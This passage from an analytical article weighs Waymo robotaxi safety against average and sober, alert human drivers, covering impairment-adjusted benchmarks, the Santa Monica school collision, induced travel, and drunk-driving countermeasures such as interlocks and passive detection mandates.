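| Driving on before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | 3,067 | New software on every car eight weeks after the first known case |
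| Entering floodwater | 3,791 | Restrictions the same day, with a permanent fix still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software on every car 11 weeks after the first case in the filing |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, and no permanent fix by late November 2026 |

The right fix depends on the fault. New software can improve how a car classifies objects, predicts movement or ranks competing priorities. If engineers don't yet have a reliable solution, keeping the cars away from whatever triggers the fault is faster and probably safer, though people there lose the service. Problems with remote staff may require more workers, better training or a change to the question shown on their screens.

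A software update can correct a fault across a whole driverless fleet at once. A new law or a police campaign may persuade some people not to drive after drinking, but it can't change every drunk driver's behavior overnight. Fleet-wide updates are an advantage if faults are rare and the operator finds and corrects them quickly.

The advantage depends on noticing a fault before it does serious harm. Releasing software gradually should help, because a new fault affects only some cars at first. Waymo did this with its August 2025 release, deploying it broadly only in mid-September. But the first known school bus incident came on September 22, after the wider release, so Waymo got no warning from the gradual rollout.

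## Should automated cars be compared with the average driver or with a sober, alert one?

Waymo and IIHS compare robotaxis with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, texting or drowsy. This is the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change the number of crashes on today's roads. A sober, alert driver is the better standard for deciding how a robotaxi should drive, and whether a careful person is safer riding in one. Waymo's injury crash rate is far enough below the average driver's that it would also be below a sober, alert driver's, on any plausible estimate of how many crashes impairment causes. It is less clear that its cars are as cautious as a careful driver before any danger is visible.

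### The case for the average driver

Waymo compares its cars with the average driver because it wants to know how they change the status quo. Researchers asked the same question about electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking when those were new. The status quo includes drunk drivers and the people they hit, so leaving drunk drivers out of the benchmark would omit much of the benefit that supporters claim for automation.

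Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare automated cars with either how people actually drive or how well a person could drive. They chose the first, partly because the data are easier to get and update. They also warn that a driverless fleet is not necessarily safe just because its crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

There is also an ethical argument for comparing automated cars with the average driver. In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers. The German car industry has used this standard ever since, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Also in 2017, a RAND Corporation study popularized the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers.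 It found that waiting for much safer cars would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

### The case for a sober, alert driver

Total crashes can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average driver in a city has 4 crashes per million miles, a careful driver who never drinks or texts has 2, and a robotaxi has 3. If robotaxis took over a representative share of the city's driving, crashes on those miles would fall by a quarter. But a careful driver who switched to robotaxis would have a crash rate 50% higher than before.

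In US law, drivers are negligent if they take less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. The standard is not how the average driver behaves, so a driver who hits someone while texting is not excused by showing that many other people text.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, starts from the industry's own case for automation. Companies often promote automated cars on the grounds that they don't drive drunk, so being "safe enough" has to mean at least being safer than a drunk driver. Writing in SAE Update (2023), Koopman asks for a car as safe as an unimpaired, undistracted driver who behaves responsibly. The last condition matters because speeding played a part in 26% of US fatal crashes in 2019, according to the slides for Koopman (2023), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*

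Simanaitis (2023) reports that Koopman also wants the comparison driver to be on the same roads, in the same conditions and in a comparable car with modern safety features. Roads make a large difference. In 2019, traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven ranged from 0.51 in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina.

The car matters in this comparison because good safety equipment can make a bad automated driver look better than it is. In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have emergency braking and many older cars don't. In that example, a person driving the same car would do better than the computer.

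Partial automation may already have raised the crash rate of cars that still crash less than the US average. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall adjusted one manufacturer's crash rates for driver age and road type. Koopman and Widen report the result as an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than with it off, though both rates were much lower than the US average.

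Comparing automated cars with a good driver requires deciding how good that driver should be. A sober 16-year-old is still a risky driver. Koopman would prefer an experienced middle-aged driver, or even a 70-year-old whose judgment makes up for slower reflexes. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions unimpaired drivers as one possible standard and no at-fault crashes as another.

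### Why nobody has measured the sober, alert crash rate

To calculate the crash rate of sober, alert drivers directly, researchers would have to subtract impaired drivers' crashes and miles from the totals. Police records give some idea of the crashes, but nobody knows how many miles impaired drivers travel. This is Waymo's main practical reason for not publishing a benchmark based on sober, alert drivers.

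The missing miles matter most when an impairment is common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drivers in a city have 400 crashes in 100 million miles, or 4 per million.

| | Crashes removed | Miles removed | Rate if only the crashes are removed | Rate if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk drivers | 20 | 1 million | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| Distracted drivers | 240 | 50 million | 1.60 | 3.20 |

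Forgetting the drunk drivers' miles hardly changes the answer. Forgetting the distracted drivers' miles makes attentive drivers look twice as safe as they are.

Distraction also comes and goes within a trip. The same person may be alert one minute and looking at a phone the next, so there is no separate group of alert drivers whose mileage anyone could count.

A benchmark for sober drivers must include crashes in which a drunk driver hits a sober one, but count only the sober driver's car. Drunk drivers hit robotaxis too, so excluding these crashes entirely would remove from the benchmark a risk that robotaxis still face.

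### How much impairment would erase Waymo's lead?

The attributable fraction, *A*, is the share of human crash involvements that would not have happened if the driver involved had been sober, alert and rested. Researchers can estimate it without the missing mileage data, using relative risks and how common impairment is among crashed drivers. The crash rate for a sober, alert driver is then the average rate × (1 − *A*).

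An automated car has a lower rate than this driver as long as

automated rate < average rate × (1 − *A*), or *A* < 1 − (automated rate ÷ average rate).

The right-hand side of the second expression is the reduction that the studies report. A car with 82% fewer crashes than the average driver therefore also has fewer than a sober, alert driver, unless impairment accounts for at least 82% of human crash involvements.

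Waymo reports injury rates of 0.67 per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. If *A* were 50%, the human rate would fall to 1.89, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower. The table repeats the calculation with the IIHS figures for police-reportable crashes, which are 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in all four cities, and 1.56 and 2.40 in San Francisco.

| Share of human crash involvements due to impairment (*A*) | Waymo's injury figures | IIHS, all four cities | IIHS, San Francisco |
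|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (average driver) | 82% lower | 68% lower | 35% lower |
| 20% | 78% lower | 61% lower | 19% lower |
| 40% | 70% lower | 47% lower | 8% higher |
| 50% | 64% lower | 37% lower | 30% higher |
| Break-even | 82% | 68% | 35% |

The 50% row is only an illustration, and the measured values suggest that the actual fraction is probably lower. The attributable fraction is about 2.5% for drunk driving and between 9% and 33% for distraction. Drivers were drowsy in about 10.7% of the reportable crashes in SHRP 2 and 1.6% of normal driving, which gives an attributable fraction of (0.107 − 0.016) ÷ (1 − 0.016), or 9%.

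If the three conditions occur independently and multiply each other's risks, the combined fraction *A* is 1 − (0.975 × 0.91 × 0.91), or 19%, with the low figure for distraction and 41% with the high one. Neither assumption is exactly right (drunk drivers are often also tired, for example), but *A* is probably between 20% and 40% for police-reported crashes.

Alcohol accounts for a larger share of injury crashes than of minor ones, so *A* should be somewhat higher for Waymo's injury figures. Even if alcohol's share were as high as it is for deaths, about 25%, the upper estimate would be only 54%. Waymo therefore still appears to have a lower injury-crash rate than a sober, alert driver across its cities as a whole.

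That conclusion doesn't hold for San Francisco on the IIHS figures, because the break-even point there falls within the plausible range. But the 35% reduction is based on only 25 Waymo crashes and a human crash rate that may be too low. Waymo's own benchmark for the city gives a break-even point of 90%.

A stricter standard would raise *A* further. If the comparison driver also never speeds and has decades of experience, *A* has to include the crashes that speeding and inexperience cause. We don't have a good estimate of that total, so we can't conclude from this calculation that Waymo's cars are safer than the best human drivers.

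Whether Waymo meets the public's expectations also depends on which driver it is compared with. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu, Yang and Xu, who found that people might tolerate automated cars that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. The average driver's injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, but a sober, alert driver's is only 3.4 times Waymo's if *A* is 40%.

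Koopman has also asked for a factor of 100, according to notes on the 2023 talk. One factor of 10 would allow for unknown failures, and the other for risk shifting from some people to others. Such a large margin makes more sense for a new system that has driven few miles than for a fleet with 271 million driverless miles.

### The simulated alert driver

Waymo has also built a computer model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking away when danger appears. It calls the model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict".

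The first part of the model sets how long the driver takes to respond. People react quickly to a sudden surprise, such as the car ahead braking hard, and more slowly to a danger that develops gradually, as Waymo (2022) explains. Waymo's researchers therefore fitted a straight line to the response times of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

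The ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, a driver would respond in 0.7 seconds to a danger that ramps up in 0.4 seconds, and in 1.5 seconds to one that takes 2 seconds. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares lowering *a* to choosing a quicker person from the population. Waymo can therefore make the test stricter or easier by changing *a*.

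The second part of the model covers what the driver does next. Braking builds up at a constant rate to a maximum, and the driver can also swerve. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, calls NIEON a pioneer for including both.

Waymo uses the model as a minimum standard for its software. It tests the software and the simulated driver in the same conflicts, each started by another road user, and compares how many collisions and injuries result.

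Waymo also tested the simulated driver on its reconstructions of the fatal crashes in Chandler. The Waymo software avoided more of the collisions than the simulated driver and reduced the risk of serious injury by more. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with the people in the original crashes, because the software and the simulated driver faced the same selected cases. The original crashes are in the sample because the people involved failed to avoid them, so almost any other driver would do better than they did.

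However, Waymo designed the model and chose its settings. The test also begins once another road user has created a conflict, so it can't show how often a more cautious driver would have avoided the conflict. That limitation mattered in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo was driving away from an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, where it had just dropped off a passenger. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked to the front of it and ran across the street from behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

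The car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated its cars' safety benefit. If the model is right, the benefit was considerable, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

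Koopman objects that the model measures only how quickly a driver brakes once the child is visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful driver would already have slowed down on seeing a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time, when it is normal for a child to step out. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that older drivers have slower reflexes than young ones but much better safety records.

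Based on Waymo's own figures, a car starting at 15.9 mph instead of 17 could have stopped completely in the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 mph. This assumes the same constant braking, which makes the distance proportional to the drop in the square of the speed. That drop is 17² − 6², or 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9.

The simulated human brakes later, so the square of the car's speed falls by only 93 (17² − 14²), compared with 253 for the robotaxi. The difference of 160 reflects the distance covered during the extra delay, which is shorter at a lower speed. A human starting at *u* mph could just stop in time if *u*² = 253 − 160 × (*u* ÷ 17), which makes *u* about 12. An attentive person driving at that speed would therefore have avoided the collision that the robotaxi had at 17 mph, assuming that both brake equally hard and that the child appears when the car is the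 same distance away.

It is harder to say whether the car was speeding. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the car had recently turned at a stop sign and could have sped up gently from 15 to 17 mph after leaving the slower zone. Even a legal speed may have been too fast for the circumstances.

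NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the collision into whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, called on Waymo to release its video, which could show what the child was doing before she ran out.

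The robotaxi probably did well compared with an average driver, who might well have passed the school at 17 mph and reacted later. Whether it did as well as a careful driver depends on how fast that driver would have been going, which Waymo's model doesn't estimate.

### Careful and competent drivers in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses both standards. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorized automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. Automated cars that were safer than the average driver only because that average includes drunk drivers could meet the second aim without meeting the first. The government aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

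The Act doesn't set a numerical crash rate for a careful and competent driver. Regulators could estimate one by adjusting the average driver's rate for impairment, or they could judge how a car behaves in particular situations, as NHTSA is doing in Santa Monica. They may need both, because a fleet with a low crash rate can still repeat a mistake around school buses, and one collision is weak evidence of how safe a whole fleet is.

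UN Regulation 157, which is in force and covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of a competent and careful driver for comparison with the system, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023). One of its driver models, developed in Japan, brakes much like NIEON. Response times and braking forces are a reasonable way to define competence in an emergency, but carefulness is harder to put into numbers because it includes slowing down in case a child appears.

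### The risks side by side

The table lists the main estimates for human and automated driving. Their outcomes and reference drivers differ, so comparisons between rows are only rough.

Drunk driving causes such a small share of police-reported crashes that the average crash rate in the IIHS study, 4.06 per million miles, is close to the rate for drivers who haven't been drinking. If the Virginia Beach ratio of 3.9 applies in Waymo's cities, a driver with a BAC of 0.08 would have about 15 crashes per million miles, or 12 times Waymo's rate of 1.28.

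| Driver or system | Compared with | Outcome measured | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a BAC of 0.08 | Driver with no alcohol | Police-reported crash | 3.9 | Lacey and colleagues |
| Driver aged 35 or over with a BAC of 0.08 | Sober driver of the same age | Driver's death in a single-vehicle crash | 8.7 | Zador and colleagues |
| Driver who is texting | Same driver in similar conditions with no other task | Crash of any severity, except tyre strikes | 2.2 | Owens and colleagues |
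| Driver with 4–5 hours of sleep | Driver with 7 hours or more | Crash that brought an ambulance and a tow truck | 2–2.7 | Calculated from Tefft |
| Driver with under 4 hours of sleep | Driver with 7 hours or more | Crash that brought an ambulance and a tow truck | About 6 | Calculated from Tefft |
| Nissan Rogue with partial automation | Rogue with crash avoidance features only | Hitting the vehicle ahead on a freeway | 0.74, probably not all due to the system | Cicchino |
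| One manufacturer's partial automation, switched on | Same feature switched off | Crash, adjusted for road type and driver age | 1.11 | Goodall, cited by Koopman and Widen |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving with a supervising driver | Manually driven Teslas on the same mix of roads | Collision that sets off an airbag or similar restraint | 0.51, not adjusted for driver or conditions | Calculated from Tesla |
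| Driverless Waymo | Average driver in the same areas | Crash with any reported injury | 0.18 | Waymo |
| Driverless Waymo | Average driver in the same areas | Police-reportable crash | 0.32 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Driverless Waymo | Sober, alert driver, if *A* is 40% | Crash with any reported injury | 0.30 | Calculated from Waymo |
| Driverless Waymo | Sober, alert driver, if *A* is 40% | Police-reportable crash | 0.53 | Calculated from Teoh and colleagues |

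## What else belongs in a fair account of road safety?

The number of crashes an automated car prevents depends on its crash rate, which trips it replaces and how much driving it adds. A robotaxi that takes home someone who would have driven drunk prevents about eight times as many crashes as one that replaces a driver who hasn't been drinking. A robotaxi that replaces a bus ride adds a little risk. Other measures against drunk driving and speeding also save lives, and they reach far more drivers than robotaxis do now.

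### Which trips do robotaxis replace?

Robotaxis drive many miles empty, while waiting for a request or going to a pickup. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for only 53.6% of the 86 million miles they drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025. To carry passengers 1 million miles, the cars drive about 1.87 million. At the IIHS study's rate of 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, they would have 2.4 crashes over that distance.

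The table compares those 2.4 crashes with what would have happened if the passengers had done something else. Drivers who haven't been drinking have about 4.0 crashes per million miles in the same cities, and a BAC of 0.08 multiplies that rate by 3.9. Ride-hailing drivers are assumed to be sober, to crash as often as other sober drivers and to drive 40% of their miles without a passenger.

| What the passenger would have done instead | Crashes per million passenger miles | With robotaxis | Change |
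|---|---|---|---|
| Driven with a BAC of 0.08 | 15.4 | 2.4 | −13.0 |
| Taken a ride-hailing car | 6.6 | 2.4 | −4.2 |
| Driven without drinking | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Driven sober, alert and rested (if *A* is 40%) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Taken a bus that runs anyway, or stayed at home | 0 | 2.4 | +2.4 |

The sober, alert driver does as well as the robotaxi here only because the robotaxi drives so many miles without passengers. On Waymo's figures, the robotaxi would have fewer injury crashes, at 1.25 per million passenger miles compared with 2.26 for the sober, alert driver.

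Ride-hailing offers some evidence on which other ways of travelling people give up when someone else drives them. 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, quotes a study that tracked the trips of 9,600 Californians. More than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced public transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles.

The evidence on whether ride-hailing reduces drunk driving is mixed. *Uber and Metropolitan Traffic Fatalities in the United States* (Brazil and Kirk, 2016) found no change in drunk-driving deaths in the largest metropolitan areas after Uber arrived. *Show Me the Way to Go Home* (Greenwood and Wattal, 2017) found that alcohol-related deaths in California fell by 3.6% to 5.6% after Uber introduced its cheaper service, but found little effect from its expensive one. *The Cost of Convenience* (Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, 2020) found that ride-hailing raised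 traffic deaths of all kinds by about 3%.

The way researchers measured ride-hailing may explain much of this disagreement. Most used the date when Uber arrived in a city, which is a poor measure of how many people used it. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained the company's records of activity by neighborhood and month. They also got inconsistent results when they used arrival dates, but from the activity records they estimated that ride-hailing had cut US alcohol-related traffic deaths by 6.1%, with the effect concentrated at night and on weekends. That is the most convincing estimate of the four, though it relies on data that Uber chose to share.

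Robotaxis might have a similar effect if they are cheap and easy to find when bars close, but there is no comparable estimate for them yet. YipitData, which analyzes electronic receipts, followed 268 regular Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who began using Waymo in late 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, but those of similar riders who never used Waymo fell by 13.2%, so Waymo doesn't seem to have drawn them away from Uber. The Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips, including those with Waymo, rose by 11%. The receipts don't show whether the extra rides replaced drunk driving, sober driving or bus trips, or were new trips.

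### How many extra miles would cancel the benefit?

If the crash rate per mile falls by a fraction *f*, the number of crashes stays the same when vehicles travel 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as many miles. About 11% more driving cancels out a 10% lower rate, and twice as much driving cancels out a 50% lower rate.

If Waymo's cars crash at one-fifth of the human rate, total miles driven would have to rise to five times their current level, an increase of 400%, before they caused a net increase in crashes. Waymo mistakenly says that driving would have to increase by over 80%, because its cars prevent more than 80% of crashes.

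That correction favors Waymo, but the word "overall" also needs correcting, and this weakens Waymo's case. Only the miles that robotaxis take over have to rise fivefold to cancel their safety benefit. Suppose people drive 100 million miles a year in a city, and robotaxis replace 10 million of them. If robotaxis then drove 50 million miles, they would cancel their own benefit, and the city's total would be 140 million miles, up by only 40%. If robotaxis replaced just 1% of the driving, a 4% rise in the total would be enough.

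Empty miles reduce this margin. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below the human benchmark per mile driven but about 67% below it per mile with a passenger on board, if California's share of empty miles applies everywhere. Trips that people wouldn't otherwise have made by car reduce the margin further. If half of the passengers would have driven sober and the other half would have taken a bus or stayed at home, robotaxis would add about 0.4 police-reportable crashes per million passenger miles, though injury crashes would still fall by about a third. The new trips also have value, particularly for people who can't drive.

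Waymo also cites research in which shared automated cars greatly reduce total driving. This would require strangers to share rides, and Abdelhalim found no sign of that. The average number of passengers per trip stayed at around 1.4. Waymo's empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, but the share of miles driven with a passenger has leveled off at 55% to 57% since mid-2025.

### What else would save the same lives?

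At its recent pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or 0.006% of all US driving. Human drivers would be involved in four or five fatal crashes over that distance, so a perfect fleet of this size could avoid about that many. Alcohol-impaired crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024. Preventing a small share of those deaths nationwide would save far more lives than robotaxis currently can.

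**Ignition interlocks** stop a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Courts and licensing agencies usually order them for people convicted of drunk driving. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that drivers were typically 67% less likely to be arrested again while the device was fitted. After it was removed, they reoffended about as often as other convicted drivers.

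Kaufman and Wiebe (2016) found 15% fewer alcohol-involved crash deaths in US states that required interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving than in states with weaker rules (*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States*). According to a headline in auto connected car news (2026), interlocks have stopped 5.7 million drunk-driving attempts. That count is a poor measure of lives saved, because most drunk trips don't end in a crash and a blocked driver may take another car.

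**Lower BAC limits** have had mixed results. Utah's fatal crash rate per mile was 19.8% lower in 2019, the first year of its 0.05 limit, than in 2016, while the rate in the rest of the country fell by 5.6%, according to a 2022 evaluation for NHTSA. This is weak evidence because it covers only one state over three years. Scotland also lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 in December 2014, but Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019) found no reduction in crashes compared with England and Wales, and suspected that police had not enforced the new limit enough. The NTSB has recommended a 0.05 limit to every US state since 2013.

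**Enforcement** works partly by making drivers expect to be caught. A 2014 review by Bergen and colleagues found that publicized checkpoints, where police stop drivers to check for signs of drinking, typically reduced fatal alcohol-related crashes by about 9%. A 2010 Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues found 11% to 44% fewer fatal and serious crashes near speed cameras. Many of the camera studies were weak, and authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, so crashes would probably have fallen anyway.

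Waymo argues that society doesn't have to choose between automated cars and other road safety measures, because private investors pay for its cars and safer roads benefit its passengers too. That is largely right about money, but one agency, NHTSA, regulates both robotaxis and ordinary cars. Its staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed delaying its new standard for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, says the delay is hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated cars, which use automatic braking too.

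### Should every new car detect a drunk driver?

Congress has already voted to require technology that could prevent much of the drunk driving in ordinary cars. In the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of November 2021, it directed the Department of Transportation to mandate the technology in all new passenger vehicles and to issue the final rule by November 2024. The system must either monitor how someone drives or measure their BAC, and it must prevent or limit driving if it detects impairment. It must also be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that the driver doesn't have to do anything, so an interlock that requires blowing into a tube doesn't qualify.

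NHTSA missed the deadline. It had asked for comments on a possible rule in January 2024, but it has never proposed one. NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives accuracy as the reason. The agency knows of no production system that can passively detect a BAC of 0.08 or more, and the error rate near the limit is still too high.

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. NHTSA warns that even a detection system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors a year. If the system wrongly flagged one sober trip in 1,000, the total would be higher than that, at about 227 million false alarms a year, or roughly one for a driver who makes 1,000 trips a year.

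The share of alarms that would be false depends on how common drunk driving is. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020. If that is right, there would be nearly two false alarms for every correct one. But if drivers were over the limit on 0.38% of trips, as among the control drivers in Virginia Beach, correct alarms would outnumber false ones by almost four to one. Letting the driver retake the test would remove many false alarms caused by random error, but few of those with a lasting cause, such as a drunk passenger's breath.

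It is also unclear what a moving car should do if it detects that its driver is drunk. Refusing to start is fairly safe, but NHTSA points out that stopping in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. The Honda in San Antonio, stationary on a highway with a drunk driver inside, is an example of the danger.

The NTSB blames NHTSA more than the technology. It first called for alcohol detection in all new vehicles after a crash in Avenal, California, in January 2020, in which a drunk driver going faster than 90 mph hit a pickup head-on. The crash killed both drivers and seven children. In its report on the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB concluded that NHTSA's failure to meet the deadline "continues to expose the public to dangers posed by impaired drivers". It wants NHTSA to start with the technology already available, for example by rewarding it in safety ratings, instead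 of pursuing a standard that may be unachievable. The NTSB (2026) repeated the recommendation in a letter to NHTSA in April.

Both agencies have a point. A system that refuses to start the car must be extraordinarily accurate, but one that only warns the driver or makes emergency braking more sensitive could make far more mistakes without stranding anyone. IIHS plans to factor such features into its top safety award by 2030.

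The mandate has survived in Congress so far. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cut off money for the rule by 268 votes to 164, according to Hoodline (2026). Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In July, McGreevy (2026) reported that Representative Scott Perry, citing privacy and cost, was pushing a bill to repeal the mandate. CBT News, a trade site for car dealers, reports that a repeal bill remains in committee.

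NHTSA expected to finish analyzing the comments by November 2026 but gave no date for proposing a rule. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that there was still no regulation in late October. The law allows an extension of up to three years, which would end in November 2027. Any rule will cover only new cars, so the benefit will grow slowly as people replace their old ones.

### Is it better to wait for safer cars?

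Delaying automated cars can also lead to more deaths, as Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), the RAND study that popularized the 10% threshold. They modeled US road deaths under different assumptions about how quickly automated cars would spread and improve. They compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved a significant number of lives in the long run, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

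A hypothetical example shows how waiting for safer automated cars can lead to more deaths. Suppose automated cars could take over driving that now kills 1,000 people a year. If they start out 10% safer than people and improve by 10 percentage points a year, they save 100 lives in the first year, 200 in the second and 900 in the ninth, when they reach 90%. A country that waits for 90% has 3,600 more deaths over the first eight years (100 + 200 + … + 800) than one that starts using them immediately.

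This assumes steady improvement, but Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars worse around school buses. How quickly the cars improve may also depend more on simulation and supervised testing than on how many people ride in them. If they would reach 90% in the ninth year with or without early deployment, deploying early still saves lives in the meantime. If they stay at 10% for a decade, the benefit of starting early is much smaller, though still positive.

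A more serious objection is that early failures could turn the public against the technology. Suppose a disaster in the second year leads the country to ban automated cars until year 14. Early deployment would then have saved 300 lives, compared with the 4,500 that the cautious country saves between years 9 and 13. On these numbers, deploying early saves more lives on average only if the chance of such a backlash is below 46%.

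The Cruise dragging shows that one badly handled crash can take a company off the road. But the rest of the industry kept going, and Waymo has grown a great deal since. A ban lasting many years therefore looks less likely than the objection suggests, although no robotaxi has yet had a disaster that killed many people at once.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, compares Waymo's results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working so well (eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*). The analogy fits the urgency but not the evidence, because a drug trial assigns patients at random and tests the product that other patients will receive. Waymo's record comes from one company's cars on the surface streets of a few warm cities, so it supports expanding that service on similar streets more than it supports approving a competitor.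 Waymo's injury crash rate easily meets RAND's 10% threshold, but the threshold still matters for companies that haven't published enough data to show whether they would meet it.

### Does it matter who bears the risk?

A drunk driver who dies in a crash chose to drive drunk, but a pedestrian hit because of a software error made no such choice. The company decided how much to test the car before putting it on the road. Some people conclude that a death caused by a robotaxi should count for more than a drunk driver's death that a robotaxi prevents.

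The case for weighing robotaxi errors differently from human ones rests partly on consent and control. Unlike a robotaxi's passengers, people crossing the street haven't chosen to be exposed to it. In Los Angeles County, only about 5% of residents had taken a driverless car in the past year, according to a University of Southern California survey reported in LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA*, while many more walk or drive near these cars. The company also profits from the risk and can do more than anyone else to reduce it. If regulators treated its errors as no worse than human ones, it would have less reason to fix them.

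The counterargument is that most of these distinctions are about blame, and a death is an equal loss whoever is to blame. Drunk drivers also kill people who did not choose the risk. More than 4,600 of the people who died in alcohol-impaired crashes in 2024 were passengers, pedestrians or people in other cars. Giving their deaths less weight than deaths from software would mean accepting more deaths in total to have fewer caused by software.

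Regulators can count all deaths equally when deciding whether to allow a robotaxi service and still hold the company responsible for the harm it causes. Liability gives the company a reason to fix its errors, without anyone having to treat a drunk driver's victim as less important than a robotaxi's. People can still disagree about how much the drunk driver's own death should count, but Waymo's reductions in injuries are large enough that the answer rarely changes the overall result.

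People seem to demand more safety from machines than from drivers. In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (*How safe is safe enough?*, 2021) found that many would not want an automated car unless it was far safer than the average driver, partly because they thought they drove better than average themselves. That belief isn't an ethical objection to automation, and most of them can't be right about their own risk, though a careful driver is right to want more than average safety. In the Los Angeles survey, 27% of people felt safe driving themselves and only 9% felt safe in a robotaxi. The survey measured feelings, so it doesn't show what level of safety people would accept.

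Pedestrians, like careful drivers, can face more risk even as total deaths fall. In an invented example, 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die in a city each year, and automation changes this to 35 occupants and 25 pedestrians. Deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrians are worse off, and they gain least from the cars. Someone who cares only about the total would accept the change, but someone who thinks each group is owed protection would want the company to fix the problem first, or at least make its cars drive more slowly where people walk.

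Waymo's record shows no such shift among the groups it reports. Injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were further below the human benchmark than injury crashes overall, and those with motorcyclists were 82% below it (8 crashes, compared with an expected 43). But these groups are broad, so a higher risk to wheelchair users or to children outside schools could go unnoticed in the pedestrian figure. Such crashes are a small part of that figure, and nobody records how far those people travel as pedestrians.
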